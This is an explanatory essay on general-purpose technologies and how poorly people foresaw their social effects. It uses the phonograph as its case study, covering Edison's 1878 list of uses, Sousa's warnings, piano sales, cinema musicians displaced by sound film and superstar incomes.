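# General-purpose technologies and the difficulty of imagining social change before it happens

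## What is a general-purpose technology?

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across much of the economy, that keeps improving over a long period, and that makes further inventions worthwhile in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists took up the term in the 1990s to explain why a few technologies appear to matter far more for economic growth than the rest. These technologies also changed where people live, what work they do and how they spend their evenings, and people at the time seem to have predicted few of those changes.

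The term "general-purpose technology" is meant to distinguish inventions like the dynamo, a machine that turns mechanical motion into electric current, from inventions like the light bulb. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the two to illustrate different patterns of growth. Cheap bulbs let people see their work better and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces bought them. Once nearly every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed at its new level, but its growth fell back to the old rate. The dynamo let factories replace the belts and shafts that ran from a steam engine with wires and electric motors, which alone saved energy. Owners then found that they could rearrange the whole factory, and engineers devised new products and processes that ran on electricity. Each of these brought a gain like the light bulb's, and the gains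 overlapped for decades. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is imperfect, since demand for lighting led companies to build central power stations.

A general-purpose technology arrives in at least three stages: invention, which produces a first working example; first commercial use, when somebody pays for it; and diffusion, its spread from the first users to everyone who will use it. For electric power, these stages were far apart. A practical dynamo existed by 1867 and commercial generating stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American factories at the turn of the century. By 1930 they supplied over 80%, according to *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992). The invention itself is also hard to date. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a 2018 review by Bekar,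 Carlaw and Lipsey, argues that a technology of this kind is a growing body of knowledge rather than a single artefact. On this view, the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line all belong to "electricity", and none of them was the critical invention.

### Three properties, tested on steam and electricity

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg started from a weakness in growth theory. Economists knew that technical change drove growth, but their models treated technology as a single quantity and could not tell the microprocessor from one more electronic gadget. They proposed that in any period a handful of technologies perform some generic function that a great many products need. For the steam engine, and later the electric motor, they took this function to be continuous rotary motion. For electronics it was binary logic. Such technologies have three properties:

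- Pervasiveness: a wide range of sectors use the technology as an input.
- Scope for improvement: the technology goes on getting cheaper or better, which draws in further users.
- Innovational complementarities: an advance in the technology makes it more profitable for its users to innovate, and their innovations make it more profitable to advance the technology.

It is the last property that separates these technologies from things that are merely common. A better motor cuts a factory's power bill, but it also raises the return on designing a new machine tool around the motor, and the new tool adds to demand for motors. (Since neither side collects the full benefit of its own inventions, both may invest too little.)

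Steam passes the test on improvement easily and the other two only with qualifications. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, assembled the British figures:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
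| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

The costs are in the prices of the day and are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a mine engine. Costs fell because engines used less fuel. Engines before James Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, Watt's burned 12.5, and the very high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century burned 2.

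Steam was less pervasive than its reputation suggests. In Britain it did not match water power until 1830, some sixty years after Watt's patent. As late as 1870, almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, and farming and most services hardly used it. The complementarities, most obviously railways, also came late. Before 1850, the main advances in textile machinery were designed for other sources of power and only later powered by steam. Crafts thinks spillovers were probably larger after 1850, when engines such as the American Corliss type delivered power more smoothly and made larger factories practical. Bekar et al. also question the generic function itself, because early steam engines produced a back-and-forth motion and one could as well argue that their real contribution was power that did not depend on a river.

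The case for electricity is stronger. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau 2003) tries to measure all three properties for the United States. To measure pervasiveness, it tracks the share of horsepower that came from electricity in fifteen manufacturing sectors. That share rose fast in every sector, from printing to lumber, between 1899 and 1919. Nearly 70% of households had electric service by 1929. The evidence for improvement is less striking. The price of electricity relative to consumer goods fell about tenfold over the twentieth century, but until 1960 it fell no faster than the price of equipment in general. That comparison probably understates the progress, because the price of a kilowatt-hour does not reflect improvements in motors.

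Innovational complementarities are the hardest to measure. Jovanovic and Rousseau point to a surge in patents per head between 1900 and 1930, which is consistent with electricity spurring invention, but a rise in all patents cannot show that electricity caused it. In 2004 the economic historians Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tried a more direct test, using citations of earlier patents in later ones. They found that electrical patents had a narrower range of citations than patents in other fields, including chemicals, and concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definition. Bekar and colleagues reply that the inventor of a washing machine or a radio does not normally cite the patents that made electric current available, and that much of the redesign of factories was never patented. Their reply is persuasive about electricity, and it also means that patent counts, the most convenient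 data on invention, are a poor guide to innovational complementarities, the most important property.

### The longer list

In a 2005 book on long-run growth, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar used a wider definition and found 24 such technologies. Their list begins with the domestication of plants and includes writing, iron, the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship, printing, railways, the motor vehicle and the internet. It also includes ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production. In the 2018 review, the same three economists set out six characteristics instead of three. A general-purpose technology complements the technologies that support it, those it makes possible, and those that transform society or politics. It also has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude and grows more complex.

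A definition that requires a general-purpose technology to have "many uses" includes electricity but excludes the railway, which only moves things. Bekar and his co-authors prefer a wider definition, which requires only that the technology be "widely used" and so also includes the railway, printing and the sailing ship. They defend including the ship at some length. Ocean trade on three-masted ships required large sums of capital at high risk, so merchants developed joint-stock companies and marine insurance. Navigators crossing the Atlantic also found that their compasses drifted from true north, which made magnetism a practical problem. William Gilbert's 1600 treatise on magnetism was an early step towards electrical science.

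Researchers still use the narrower three-part test. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) ask whether a technology is widely adopted, spurs further innovations and keeps improving.

### Measuring the effect on growth

Arguments about these technologies rely on two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, or per worker where data on hours are missing. It can rise because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs combined, so it rises only when the same labour and capital produce more.

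Growth accounting is the method that separates the two. It assumes that output Y depends on capital K, labour L and a level of efficiency A, and that competitive markets pay each input what it adds to output. An input's share of national income then serves as its weight. For Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries Crafts gives capital a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6:

growth of Y = 0.4 × growth of K + 0.6 × growth of L + growth of A

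Between 1831 and 1873 British output grew by 2.4% a year. Capital grew by about 2.25% a year, which accounts for 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.90 points of this. Labour grew by about 1.25% a year, which accounts for 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 points. The remaining 0.75 points are growth in total factor productivity. Labour productivity grew by 2.4 − 1.25 = 1.15% a year. Growth in capital per worker, at 1% a year, contributed 0.40 points of this, and total factor productivity contributed the other 0.75.

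Economists look for a technology's contribution to growth in three places: the extra capital that firms hold in the form of the new machines, efficiency gains in making or running those machines, and efficiency gains elsewhere that the machines made possible. Crafts estimated the first two for steam and found that they were very small before 1830 and largest after 1850, but he did not estimate the third. This is a serious gap, because innovational complementarities should produce exactly those gains elsewhere. Total factor productivity is also calculated as a remainder, so it includes errors in measuring capital and labour as well as real advances. And the method describes what happened, but does not show how fast the economy would have grown without the technology.

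Some economists include an effect on growth in the definition, but that effect does not always appear. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared the electrification of manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity. The gains varied widely between countries and industries, and they doubt that the concept can predict growth. Bekar and his co-authors respond that a technology should qualify by its technical characteristics alone, so calling something a general-purpose technology would not imply that it raises growth. They give the example of lasers, which are used in shops, hospitals and observatories but fitted into existing ways of working and caused no visible upheaval in the economy.

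### Is the category a product of hindsight?

Critics have objected most to where the boundary of the category is drawn. In a 2006 review of the 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr asked why its list of general-purpose technologies included ships and printing presses but not the screw, the pulley or the ball bearing. A screw goes into almost any machine, whereas a printing press yields one kind of output, which people use for many things. Alexander Field, another economic historian, observed in 2011 that the cotton gin had one purpose and very large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but trivial effects. Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computing had enough in common to share a label.

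The 2018 review answers these objections. The felt-tipped pen does not qualify as a general-purpose technology because it has close substitutes. The cotton gin is consistent with the theory, which does not claim that only general-purpose technologies have large effects. The boundary is blurred because technologies range continuously from very specific to very general, but economists also distinguish monopolies from competitive industries although no exact number of firms divides the two.

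This is a fair defence of the label as a tool for building theories, but it is less convincing on the problem of hindsight. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) rejects the requirement that there be no close substitutes, noting that gas and electricity companies competed hard to supply British homes in the 1930s. Both sides have a point, because whether electricity had close substitutes depends on the date. In 1935 gas could also cook a meal and heat a room, but it cannot run a computer. Later inventions made electricity irreplaceable, so nobody could have applied the test properly at the beginning.

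Bekar and his co-authors concede much of this. They say the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no definite moment when it became one. They also say that observers recognised the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early but were surprised by the computer and the internet, which began with narrower purposes. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential of a general-purpose technology but, at least by 2018, had never become efficient enough to realise it. Anyone who reasons only from a list of past successes, which leaves out such cases, will overestimate the chance that a promising technology will transform the economy.

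### What people can fail to imagine

Sound recording is not usually listed as a general-purpose technology. It only stores sound and plays it back, and it made little difference to how a farm or a steel mill ran. It is still a good test of foresight, partly because it is so limited. Someone trying to predict the phonograph's effects in 1880 had mainly to think about what people would do with stored sound, whereas predicting the effects of electricity would have meant following thousands of later inventions through every industry. People could understand the phonograph from a demonstration, and its promoters published their expectations. The changes that followed were largely changes of habit, which hardly show up in growth accounting.

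Whether a technology is broad or narrow, people can fail to imagine the device, its direct uses or its indirect effects. They fail to imagine the device when nobody pictures it or nobody believes it could work. In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent Americans what life would be like a century later, and none of them foresaw the aeroplane.

Direct uses are what people buy a technology to do, and they can be hard to foresee even after the device exists. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that sewing, polishing and cutting were done by hand and did not look like work for a rotating shaft. Few people would have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a computing problem. High prices also made such uses harder to foresee. Replacing a gear with a circuit made no sense until circuits became extremely cheap, so a forecaster had to guess how far their price would fall as well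 as what they could be used for.

Indirect effects are the changes in habits, jobs, prices or institutions that follow once many people use a technology. Families bought cars to get around, and together they helped create the suburb without intending to. Households bought washing machines to wash clothes, and some economists argue that such appliances helped bring more women into paid work by reducing the hours spent on housework. These effects depend on how other people respond and what else they invent, so studying the machine closely will not reveal them. Someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted that most American families would own a car and drive it to work and to the shops, and still have expected towns to keep their shape.

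## What did recorded music change, and what had people expected?

Before the late 1870s, people could hear music only while somebody nearby was playing or singing, except for the few fixed tunes played by musical boxes and barrel organs. A family that wanted music at home usually had to make it. The historian James Parton wrote in 1867 that only the kitchen stove mattered more to the American home than the piano, according to American Heritage's *The Piano In The Parlor*, and Americans were then buying about 25,000 new pianos a year.

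Outside the home, people sang in church, listened to the town band and danced to small groups that had to stop for a rest. Fine professional playing was scarce. In Edward Bellamy's 1888 novel *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887*, a young woman living in the year 2000 cannot understand how people put up with concerts, which were rare and expensive, began when somebody else chose, and made listeners sit for hours through pieces they did not care for. She supposes that this is why they endured so much bad playing at home. The narrator, a man of 1887, agrees that for most people the only alternative was no music at all.

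Thomas Edison's phonograph of 1877 was the first machine that could play back recorded sound. The phonautograph, invented twenty years earlier, only drew sound waves on paper. In the phonograph, a voice shook a thin plate, and a point fixed to the plate dented a moving sheet of tinfoil. When the point ran over the dents again, the plate vibrated as it had before and reproduced the voice.

### Edison's list of uses

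Edison set out his expectations in *The Phonograph and its Future*, published in the North American Review for May and June 1878. He confined himself to what he had achieved and what he thought probable, and left the possible to scientists and the press. He admitted to a "somewhat chaotic condition of mind" about where to draw the line between the probable and the possible. But he was clear that the phonograph's "main utility" was letter-writing and other dictation. According to a reader's letter in American Heritage (1986), he had offered that February to try the machine on one of General Benjamin Butler's stenographers.

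| Use | What Edison expected in 1878 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and dictation | Businessmen would post spoken letters and do without clerks | Offices used dictating machines for most of the twentieth century, but typists wrote out the words. Spoken messages became common only with smartphones |
| Testimony | Witnesses would speak into the machine | Some courts replaced stenographers with tape recorders from the 1960s |
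| Books | Readers would record books for the blind, the sick and people with busy hands | Libraries lent talking books to blind people from the 1930s. A general market grew with cassettes in the 1980s |
| Teaching | Pupils would learn elocution and spelling from it | Language courses sold from about 1900. Children went on learning to spell from teachers |
| Music | A visitor would leave a song for the evening's guests. The machine would teach tunes and sing children to sleep | This became the main use in the 1890s, mostly through recordings of professionals |
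| Family record | Voices and last words would "outrank the photograph" | Photographs stayed far more common |
| Musical boxes | A box that sang would replace the musical box | This had largely happened by the 1910s |
| Toys | Children would have a talking doll by Christmas | Edison's doll reached the shops in 1890 and failed within weeks. Mattel's Chatty Cathy, with a small record inside, succeeded around 1960 |
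| Clocks | A clock would announce lunch and send a suitor home at ten | Talking clocks stayed a novelty. From the 1930s people could telephone a recorded voice for the time |
| Advertising | He mentioned it without details | Recorded advertisements became routine on radio |
| Speeches | Future generations would hear great men | Edison's agent in London recorded William Gladstone in 1888 |
| Languages | Recordings would preserve them | Ethnologists recorded Native American speech from 1890 |
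| Telephone | Calls would leave a record, so partners would rather telephone than talk face to face | Answering machines spread in the 1980s. Most private calls still leave no recording |

Almost everything on the list happened in some form, though often fifty years or more later and with tape or electronics in place of foil. Edison misjudged which use would matter most, and he designed the machine to suit his ranking. He called the loss of tone in playback "a non-essential", which is fair enough for a business letter. He hoped that a sheet would survive 50 to 100 plays and thought this enough for all practical purposes, but a family with a favourite song could wear one out in a month or two. Music got four sentences of its own, none of them about buying a professional's performance. (The soprano Adelina Patti appears later, under musical boxes.)

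At least one newspaper gave music even less weight. The Chicago Tribune's *The Future of the Phonograph* (1 May 1878) included one sentence on music and several sentences of jokes about a clock that would send a suitor home. The writer also believed that Edison considered the link with the telephone the most important prospect.

Ten years later Edison, in *The Perfected Phonograph*, announced that events had verified his predictions, although the improved machine was only then going on sale. He meant that the machine could now perform all the functions he had listed, regardless of demand. It had wax cylinders and an electric motor, but it held much less than he had promised. In 1878 he had calculated that a ten-inch sheet could hold 40,000 words, and the standard cylinder of 1888 held 800 to 1,000.

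Music was still only fourth in Edison's summary of ten uses, but he also described a new way of listening, in which a person sitting alone could order an assortment of songs, piano pieces and stories by post and hear them "without moving from his chair". He also described a telephone that would announce its owner's absence. He even suggested an indirect effect, that hearing their own voices would make men brief, businesslike and straightforward, though there is little sign that it did.

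The office trade in phonographs was disappointing, and the company that leased them to American businesses failed in 1894. By then some of its agents were earning money from coin-operated machines in saloons and arcades, where customers paid a nickel to hear a song through ear tubes. Columbia's first catalogue, in 1890, already offered 50 cylinders by the United States Marine Band, according to Lost Magazine's *John Philip Sousa vs. "Canned Music"*.

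### Bellamy's telephone and Sousa's warning

Bellamy anticipated everyday listening better than Edison had, although he left out recording. In his Boston of the year 2000, telephone wires connect every house to a few halls where musicians play around the clock. Subscribers pay a small fee and use a printed programme to choose among four performances in progress. Each bedroom has a receiver at the head of the bed for people who cannot sleep, with a screw for adjusting the volume. People still learn to sing and play, but they seldom perform in company because the professionals are so much better.

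Bellamy's guess that music would reach homes by telephone was sensible. Visitors to a Paris exhibition in 1881 had listened to the opera by wire, while the tinfoil phonograph gave a short and scratchy imitation of a voice. But live music by telephone and recorded music affect musicians differently. Bellamy's halls need performers at every hour, so he imagined a large corps in which each person plays briefly, whereas a recording needs them to perform only once.

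John Philip Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, wrote as an opponent. Sousa was America's best-known bandleader and composer of marches, and he attacked phonographs together with player pianos, which play themselves from a punched paper roll. He admitted to a personal interest. Composers earned nothing from rolls or records of their work, and Congress was considering a bill to change that. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, places the article within a campaign for the copyright revision of 1909, while allowing that Sousa's concern for amateurs may have been sincere. So the predictions are partly advocacy, and a few are jokes. They turned out as follows:

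- Families would stop buying cheap instruments. Sousa thought this had begun. He was wrong about pianos, but output of reed organs, a cheaper keyboard instrument for the parlour, peaked in 1904 and then fell steadily until 1931, according to Fabricant (1940), in *The Output of Individual Manufacturing Industries*.
- Children would stop practising, and amateurs and their teachers would disappear. They did not, although playing ceased to be the usual way to have music at home.
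- Singing would go out of vogue, and the nation's throats and chests would weaken. This was wrong, and he can hardly have meant the second part seriously.
- Mothers would let a machine sing their babies to sleep. Many parents now do, and many also sing. Edison had offered the same thing as an advantage.
- Children would become "human phonographs", copying without expression. Musicians did copy records, but they made new styles out of what they copied.
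- Congregations would sing less well. Nobody has good evidence either way.
- A tireless machine would replace the dance orchestra. This was right but slow. Dance bands flourished into the 1940s, and jukeboxes and disc jockeys later took over much of their work.
- The country band would vanish. Town bands did decline, but cars, cinema and radio competed for the same evenings, and school bands grew.
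- Campers and canoeists would take machines with them. Within a decade they could buy portable gramophones, and soldiers carried them to the Western Front.
- Regiments would march behind a phonograph and never hear a bugle again. Military bands survive. At American military funerals, however, a shortage of buglers has led honour guards to use a bugle with a hidden speaker.
- Unpaid composers would stop writing. The 1909 law removed the condition by giving them two cents for each roll or record.

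His broadest charge, that musical taste would deteriorate, is a matter of judgement that no count could settle.

### What happened to playing at home

Piano sales are a closer test of Sousa's main claim. The totals below come from Bluebook of Pianos' *U.S. Piano Sales History* and, for 1931, from Census figures in the Mechanical Music Digest, a forum for collectors. The Digest also lists player pianos separately from 1921 on, and *1909 Production of Player Pianos* (Finger, 2001) gives the earlier split.

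| Year | All new pianos | Player pianos | Ordinary pianos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 364,545 | about 34,000 | about 330,000 |
| 1921 | 221,210 | 114,288 | 106,922 |
| 1923 | 347,589 | 194,855 | 152,734 |
| 1925 | 306,584 | 168,393 | 138,191 |
| 1927 | 218,140 | 95,454 | 122,686 |
| 1929 | 130,973 | 37,004 | 93,969 |
| 1931 | 51,370 | 2,744 | 48,626 |

Americans bought 171,138 pianos in 1900, and annual sales had more than doubled by 1909, during the phonograph's first decade as a common household object. Total sales in 1923 were almost the same as in 1909, but sales of ordinary pianos had fallen by more than half, while player pianos had grown from under a tenth of the market to 56%. Radio cannot explain much of this change, because regular broadcasting was only about three years old in 1923. Sousa was therefore partly right about the years just after he wrote, though the substitute visible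 in the figures is the player piano, which owners could also play by hand. The figures don't show how far the phonograph also discouraged people from learning to play.

Radio seems a more likely cause of the second fall, after 1923. Former manufacturers told the historian Dave Bowers in the 1960s that the player piano had coexisted with the phonograph but not with radio, according to a quotation in the Mechanical Music Digest. They were old men explaining the loss of their own businesses, but the timing supports them. *Musical Instruments Displaced*, a 1929 article on the Census figures, attributed the fall in piano output to radio and noted that record sales had risen. The Depression then eliminated most of the remaining sales, and in 1932 Americans bought 27,274 pianos.

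Piano sales later recovered, reaching 282,172 in 1978, when households also had television and long-playing records. That was 1.3 pianos sold per thousand people, compared with 4 in 1909. By 2007 the figure was 0.2. Sales of new pianos exaggerate the decline in amateur music-making, since pianos last for decades and many amateurs moved to guitars and electronic keyboards.

### Musicians in cinemas

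Silent films needed live accompaniment, and by the 1920s cinemas employed a large share of America's theatre musicians. Recorded music replaced these players directly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) used the union's accounts to make a rough count of theatre musicians, based on how many paid a compulsory levy of 2% of their income. The number fell from 19,780 in the year to mid-1929 to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after. Between January 1929 and January 1931, the number of cinemas with sound equipment rose from 1,300 to 13,128, out of about 22,000.

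The bureau attributed the losses mainly to the recorded score that came with each film rather than to recorded speech. Picture palaces such as the Roxy in New York kept orchestras of 50 to 75 players because they also put on concerts and vaudeville. But ordinary cinemas, which had each employed one to seven musicians, dismissed them.

Sound equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra cost nearly $50,000 a year, according to Local 802 AFM, the New York branch of the musicians' union. An owner who replaced such an orchestra could therefore recover the cost of the equipment in under four months. A small cinema saved much less. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, reproduces the bureau's case files, including that of a pianist who had earned about $40 a week. At that wage, even the cheapest equipment would have taken more than four years to pay off. Owners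 of small cinemas probably bought it because audiences wanted talking pictures, and the pianist lost his job as a side effect.

People close to these events misjudged them too. Joseph Weber, the president of the musicians' union, told members that their hardship would last a year or so. *The Birth of the Talkies* recounts that in April 1929 the New York Times described the crisis as over because the new sound studios were hiring orchestras. A year later, about 400 studio musicians were supplying film music for the whole country, according to the newspaper report *Talkie Victims* (1930). The report also blamed sound film for putting most of 140,000 musicians out of work, which cannot be right, since fewer than 20,000 had worked in theatres.

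Other people gained from sound film. A sound projector needed two licensed operators, where a silent one had needed a man and a boy. The cinema chains claimed that the new projection jobs outnumbered the musicians' jobs lost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not verify this claim, which seems doubtful because the projectionists' and stagehands' union grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931. In any case, the new jobs did not go to the musicians who had lost theirs. Songwriters did very well, and George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract with the Fox studio for their first sound film.

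The Depression must have caused some of the later job losses. In July 1931 a member of parliament asked how many of Britain's 4,478 unemployed musicians had lost their work to talking films, but the Minister of Labour had no information (Hansard, 1931). In the United States, however, cinemas did 30% more business in 1929 than in 1928, so a slump cannot explain why they began dismissing musicians. Owners could do without musicians only after engineers had combined recording with electrical amplification and a way to keep sound and picture together. The phonograph had already existed for half a century without displacing pit orchestras.

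### Shorter songs, distant teachers and solitary listeners

Recording also changed the music itself. A ten-inch disc of the early twentieth century held about three minutes a side, so performers cut songs and dance pieces to fit. In 1925 Igor Stravinsky wrote each movement of his *Serenade in A* to fit one side of a record. Early recording horns picked up large ensembles badly, and the Marine Band that recorded for Columbia had eight men. Long-playing records removed the three-minute limit in 1948, and jazz and rock musicians later filled whole sides with single pieces. Most popular songs stayed near three minutes, a convention that began with the early discs and lasted partly because singles still had short sides and radio stations liked short songs.

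Records helped people learn music, which was almost the reverse of what Sousa expected. He could not imagine that a performance by a machine would inspire a future Mozart. Warfield reports that Paul Cromelin, a vice president of the Columbia Phonograph Company, replied in 1906 that records would give talented people in remote places lessons from the greatest living singers. Cromelin was selling phonographs, but his prediction was more accurate than Sousa's. Around 1919 the teenage Bix Beiderbecke taught himself jazz cornet in Iowa by playing along with records from New York. In the early 1960s Mick Jagger and Keith Richards learned the Chicago blues in the suburbs of London from imported discs. Sheet music could not have taught them the tone and timing. Radio was less useful for this than records, because a broadcast goes by once, while a learner can repeat a phrase on a record until he has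 it. Even Cromelin seems to have expected pupils to learn to sing as the masters did, and he did not suggest that they would produce new kinds of music.

The first arcade customers listened to recordings through tubes, one or two at a time. Horns and then loudspeakers let a whole room listen to the phonograph, and listening alone in public became ordinary only after Sony introduced the Walkman cassette player in 1979. Edison's man in his chair and Bellamy's sleepless subscriber are both closer to private listening than Sousa's nearest example, a sportsman with a phonograph at a campfire, though Smithsonian Magazine credits Sousa with foreseeing the age of earbuds.

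### Why a few performers came to earn so much

Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the late nineteenth century, argued in his *Principles of Economics* that singers could not increase their earnings as much as businessmen could. Businessmen were growing richer by directing ever larger enterprises, but only so many people could hear one voice. He therefore doubted that any singer would earn much more than the £10,000 that the soprano Elizabeth Billington reportedly made in a season around 1801. According to the BBC programme *Gramophone*, that is about £687,000 in today's money, or 1% of what a solo artist of similar fame now makes in a year.

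In 1981 the American economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small advantage in talent can bring a very large advantage in income. His argument requires that listeners regard several mediocre performances as a poor substitute for one excellent performance, and that a performer can serve more listeners at little extra cost.

Suppose that 100 towns each have 1,000 households and one singer, and that every household spends $10 a year on hearing songs. Without recordings, each singer earns $10,000, and the best of them earns no more than the worst because nobody outside her town can hear her. Now suppose that recordings arrive and each household moves $6 of its $10 to them. The best singer is only slightly better than the next, but her record costs no more than anyone else's, so she takes half of all record sales. The next nine singers share the other half. Leaving aside the cost of making records,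 the same $1,000,000 now divides like this:

| Singer | Live income | Record income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best | $4,000 | $300,000 | $304,000 |
| Each of the next nine | $4,000 | $33,333 | $37,333 |
| Each of the other ninety | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

If each singer needs $5,000 to live on, ninety of them will look for other work, even though nobody has become less talented and households spend as much as before. The example assumes that singers keep the money from their records, but many early singers did not, because companies often paid them a flat fee for each session.

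Economists have tested the mechanism on television, where the evidence is better than for records. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) starts from a model in which a performer of talent t on a stage of size s brings in revenue proportional to (s × t)^(1/φ). φ measures how hard it is to produce on a large scale, and a technology like television lowers it. If one performer has twice another's talent and a stage twice as large, she brings in twice as much revenue when φ = 2 and four times as much when φ = 1. When φ falls, the model predicts more very high incomes, smaller gains just below the top, fewer middling jobs and lower employment overall.

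American television offered a natural experiment because early stations mostly had to film near their own antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a bigger audience. Koenig estimated in an earlier version of his study that the audience for top entertainers nearly tripled. Using Census data from 1940 to 1970, he compared 722 local labour markets as stations opened in some and not in others. A station raised the share of local entertainers whose pay put them in the top 1% of American earners from about 4% to 8%. Jobs in the middle of the pay range declined. Employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in places that received a television signal, though the true fall could be close to 1% or above 20%.

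Stations might have opened in places where entertainers were about to prosper anyway. To check, Koenig looked at towns that were next in line for a station when the government froze new licences in 1948, and found no such changes there. The videotape recorder allowed a second check. After it appeared in 1956, producers could record a show once and send it everywhere, and the advantage of having a local station disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist who had been a favourite in Los Angeles, failed to become a national star and by the 1960s was reportedly teaching piano again. The study shows that the mechanism affects entertainers' pay and that a wider market can turn a local star back into an ordinary performer, but it does not measure what the phonograph did to singers in 1910.

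### Which failure of imagination was it?

Once the phonograph existed, people were fairly good at listing its direct uses but poor at judging which would matter. The indirect effects were much harder to predict. Sousa made the most serious attempt, imagining musical life as he knew it and removing the players one group at a time. This worked for town bands and dance orchestras, but he could not use it to foresee musicians who would learn from records and then play something new, because they did not yet exist. The cinema pianist is an even clearer example of an effect people could not foresee, since there were no cinemas when Edison published his list of the phonograph's uses in 1878.

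## Could the phonograph have been built centuries earlier?

Edison's tinfoil phonograph of 1877 had no electrical parts and no engine, and a good clockmaker of 1700 would have understood every piece of it. Historians have asked why nobody built one sooner. Inventors may have lacked the idea, a reason to pursue it, or some part that was unavailable before the nineteenth century.

### How a mechanical phonograph works

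Sound is a rapid series of small rises and falls in air pressure, and a tinfoil phonograph stores them as changes in the depth of a groove. Sagers, McNeese and Wilson (2011), in *Analysis of a homemade Edison tinfoil phonograph*, explain the process from a replica they built, and Edison's patent gives the dimensions:

1. A person speaks into a horn or mouthpiece, which directs the sound onto a diaphragm, a thin plate held at its rim.
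2. The diaphragm moves in and out with the pressure and carries a stylus, a hard point, with it.
3. The stylus presses dents into foil wrapped around a brass cylinder. The brass has a spiral groove, ten turns to the inch, so that the foil has room to bend.
4. The speaker turns a crank. The axle is a feed screw, also with ten threads to the inch, so each turn shifts the cylinder sideways by exactly one groove and the stylus never crosses its own track.
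5. To play the recording, the speaker winds the cylinder back and runs a stylus over the dents. They push the stylus and diaphragm through the earlier movements, and the diaphragm shakes the air.

*Edison Tin-foil Phonograph* (Hillman, 1977) reviews another replica as if it were a new hi-fi product. At one turn a second, the replica recorded for 32 seconds. Its cylinder was about 10 centimetres across, so about 32 centimetres of foil passed the stylus each second, and a tone of 1,000 vibrations a second would leave dents a third of a millimetre apart.

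### Six old parts

*From Tin Foil to Stereo* (Read and Welch, 1976), a technical history of recording, divides Edison's phonograph into six parts and traces the history of each.

| Part | Earlier examples, according to Read and Welch | Good enough for a phonograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Trumpet | Ancient ear trumpets; Leonardo da Vinci's speaking tubes for a palace in Milan | Yes, and a speaker could manage with a short mouthpiece |
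| Diaphragm | Drum skins; the eardrum, which Greek physicians knew from dissection | Probably |
| Stylus | Assyrian and Egyptian writing tools | Yes |
| Moving surface | Lathes | Yes, with skilled metalwork |
| Feed screw | Archimedes | Doubtful before the late fifteenth century |
| Wheel | Prehistory | Yes |

The feed screw is the weakest entry, because the thread on Edison's axle had to match the groove under the foil, whereas a screw for lifting water can be crude. Lathes that used a screw to move the cutting tool date from the late fifteenth century. An earlier builder could have done without a feed screw by pulling a straight strip of foil under the stylus, though two metres would hold only about six seconds of speech.

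A more serious omission from the six parts is the material that takes the dents. Read and Welch write that the "only need" was to learn how to press the shape of a sound wave into a soft substance so that the process could run in reverse. They add that this took a great step in thinking. It was also a difficult mechanical problem.

### What a usable machine needed

A phonograph's recording surface must be soft enough for the weak force of a voice to mark it, yet stiff enough to push the stylus on playback. Villchur argues in the 1952 article *Reproduction of Sound* that this conflict was the real obstacle to building a phonograph sooner. Earlier instruments traced sound in soot, which a stylus could mark easily but which could not move the stylus. Nobody could yet measure the pressure of sound accurately, and experimenters underestimated how well a voice could mark a solid material.

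Foil was a workable compromise because the stylus pressed on it much more lightly in playback than in recording, so it kept enough of its shape to reproduce the sound. But each playing flattened the dents, and after a few plays the recording was useless, according to UCSB Library's *Tinfoil Recordings*.

Foil was also an old material. Venetian mirror-makers used tin foil in the sixteenth century. Edison bought a patented kind with a lead core, but *Original Phonographic Tinfoil*, a guide for collectors, concludes that the foils of the time varied a good deal, so he probably did not depend on it. Wax is older still, and the Romans wrote on wax tablets. But Chichester Bell and Sumner Tainter did not introduce their wax machine until 1886, nine years after Edison had shown that the principle worked. It cut its groove with a sharp stylus and played it with a rounded one, which did far less damage.

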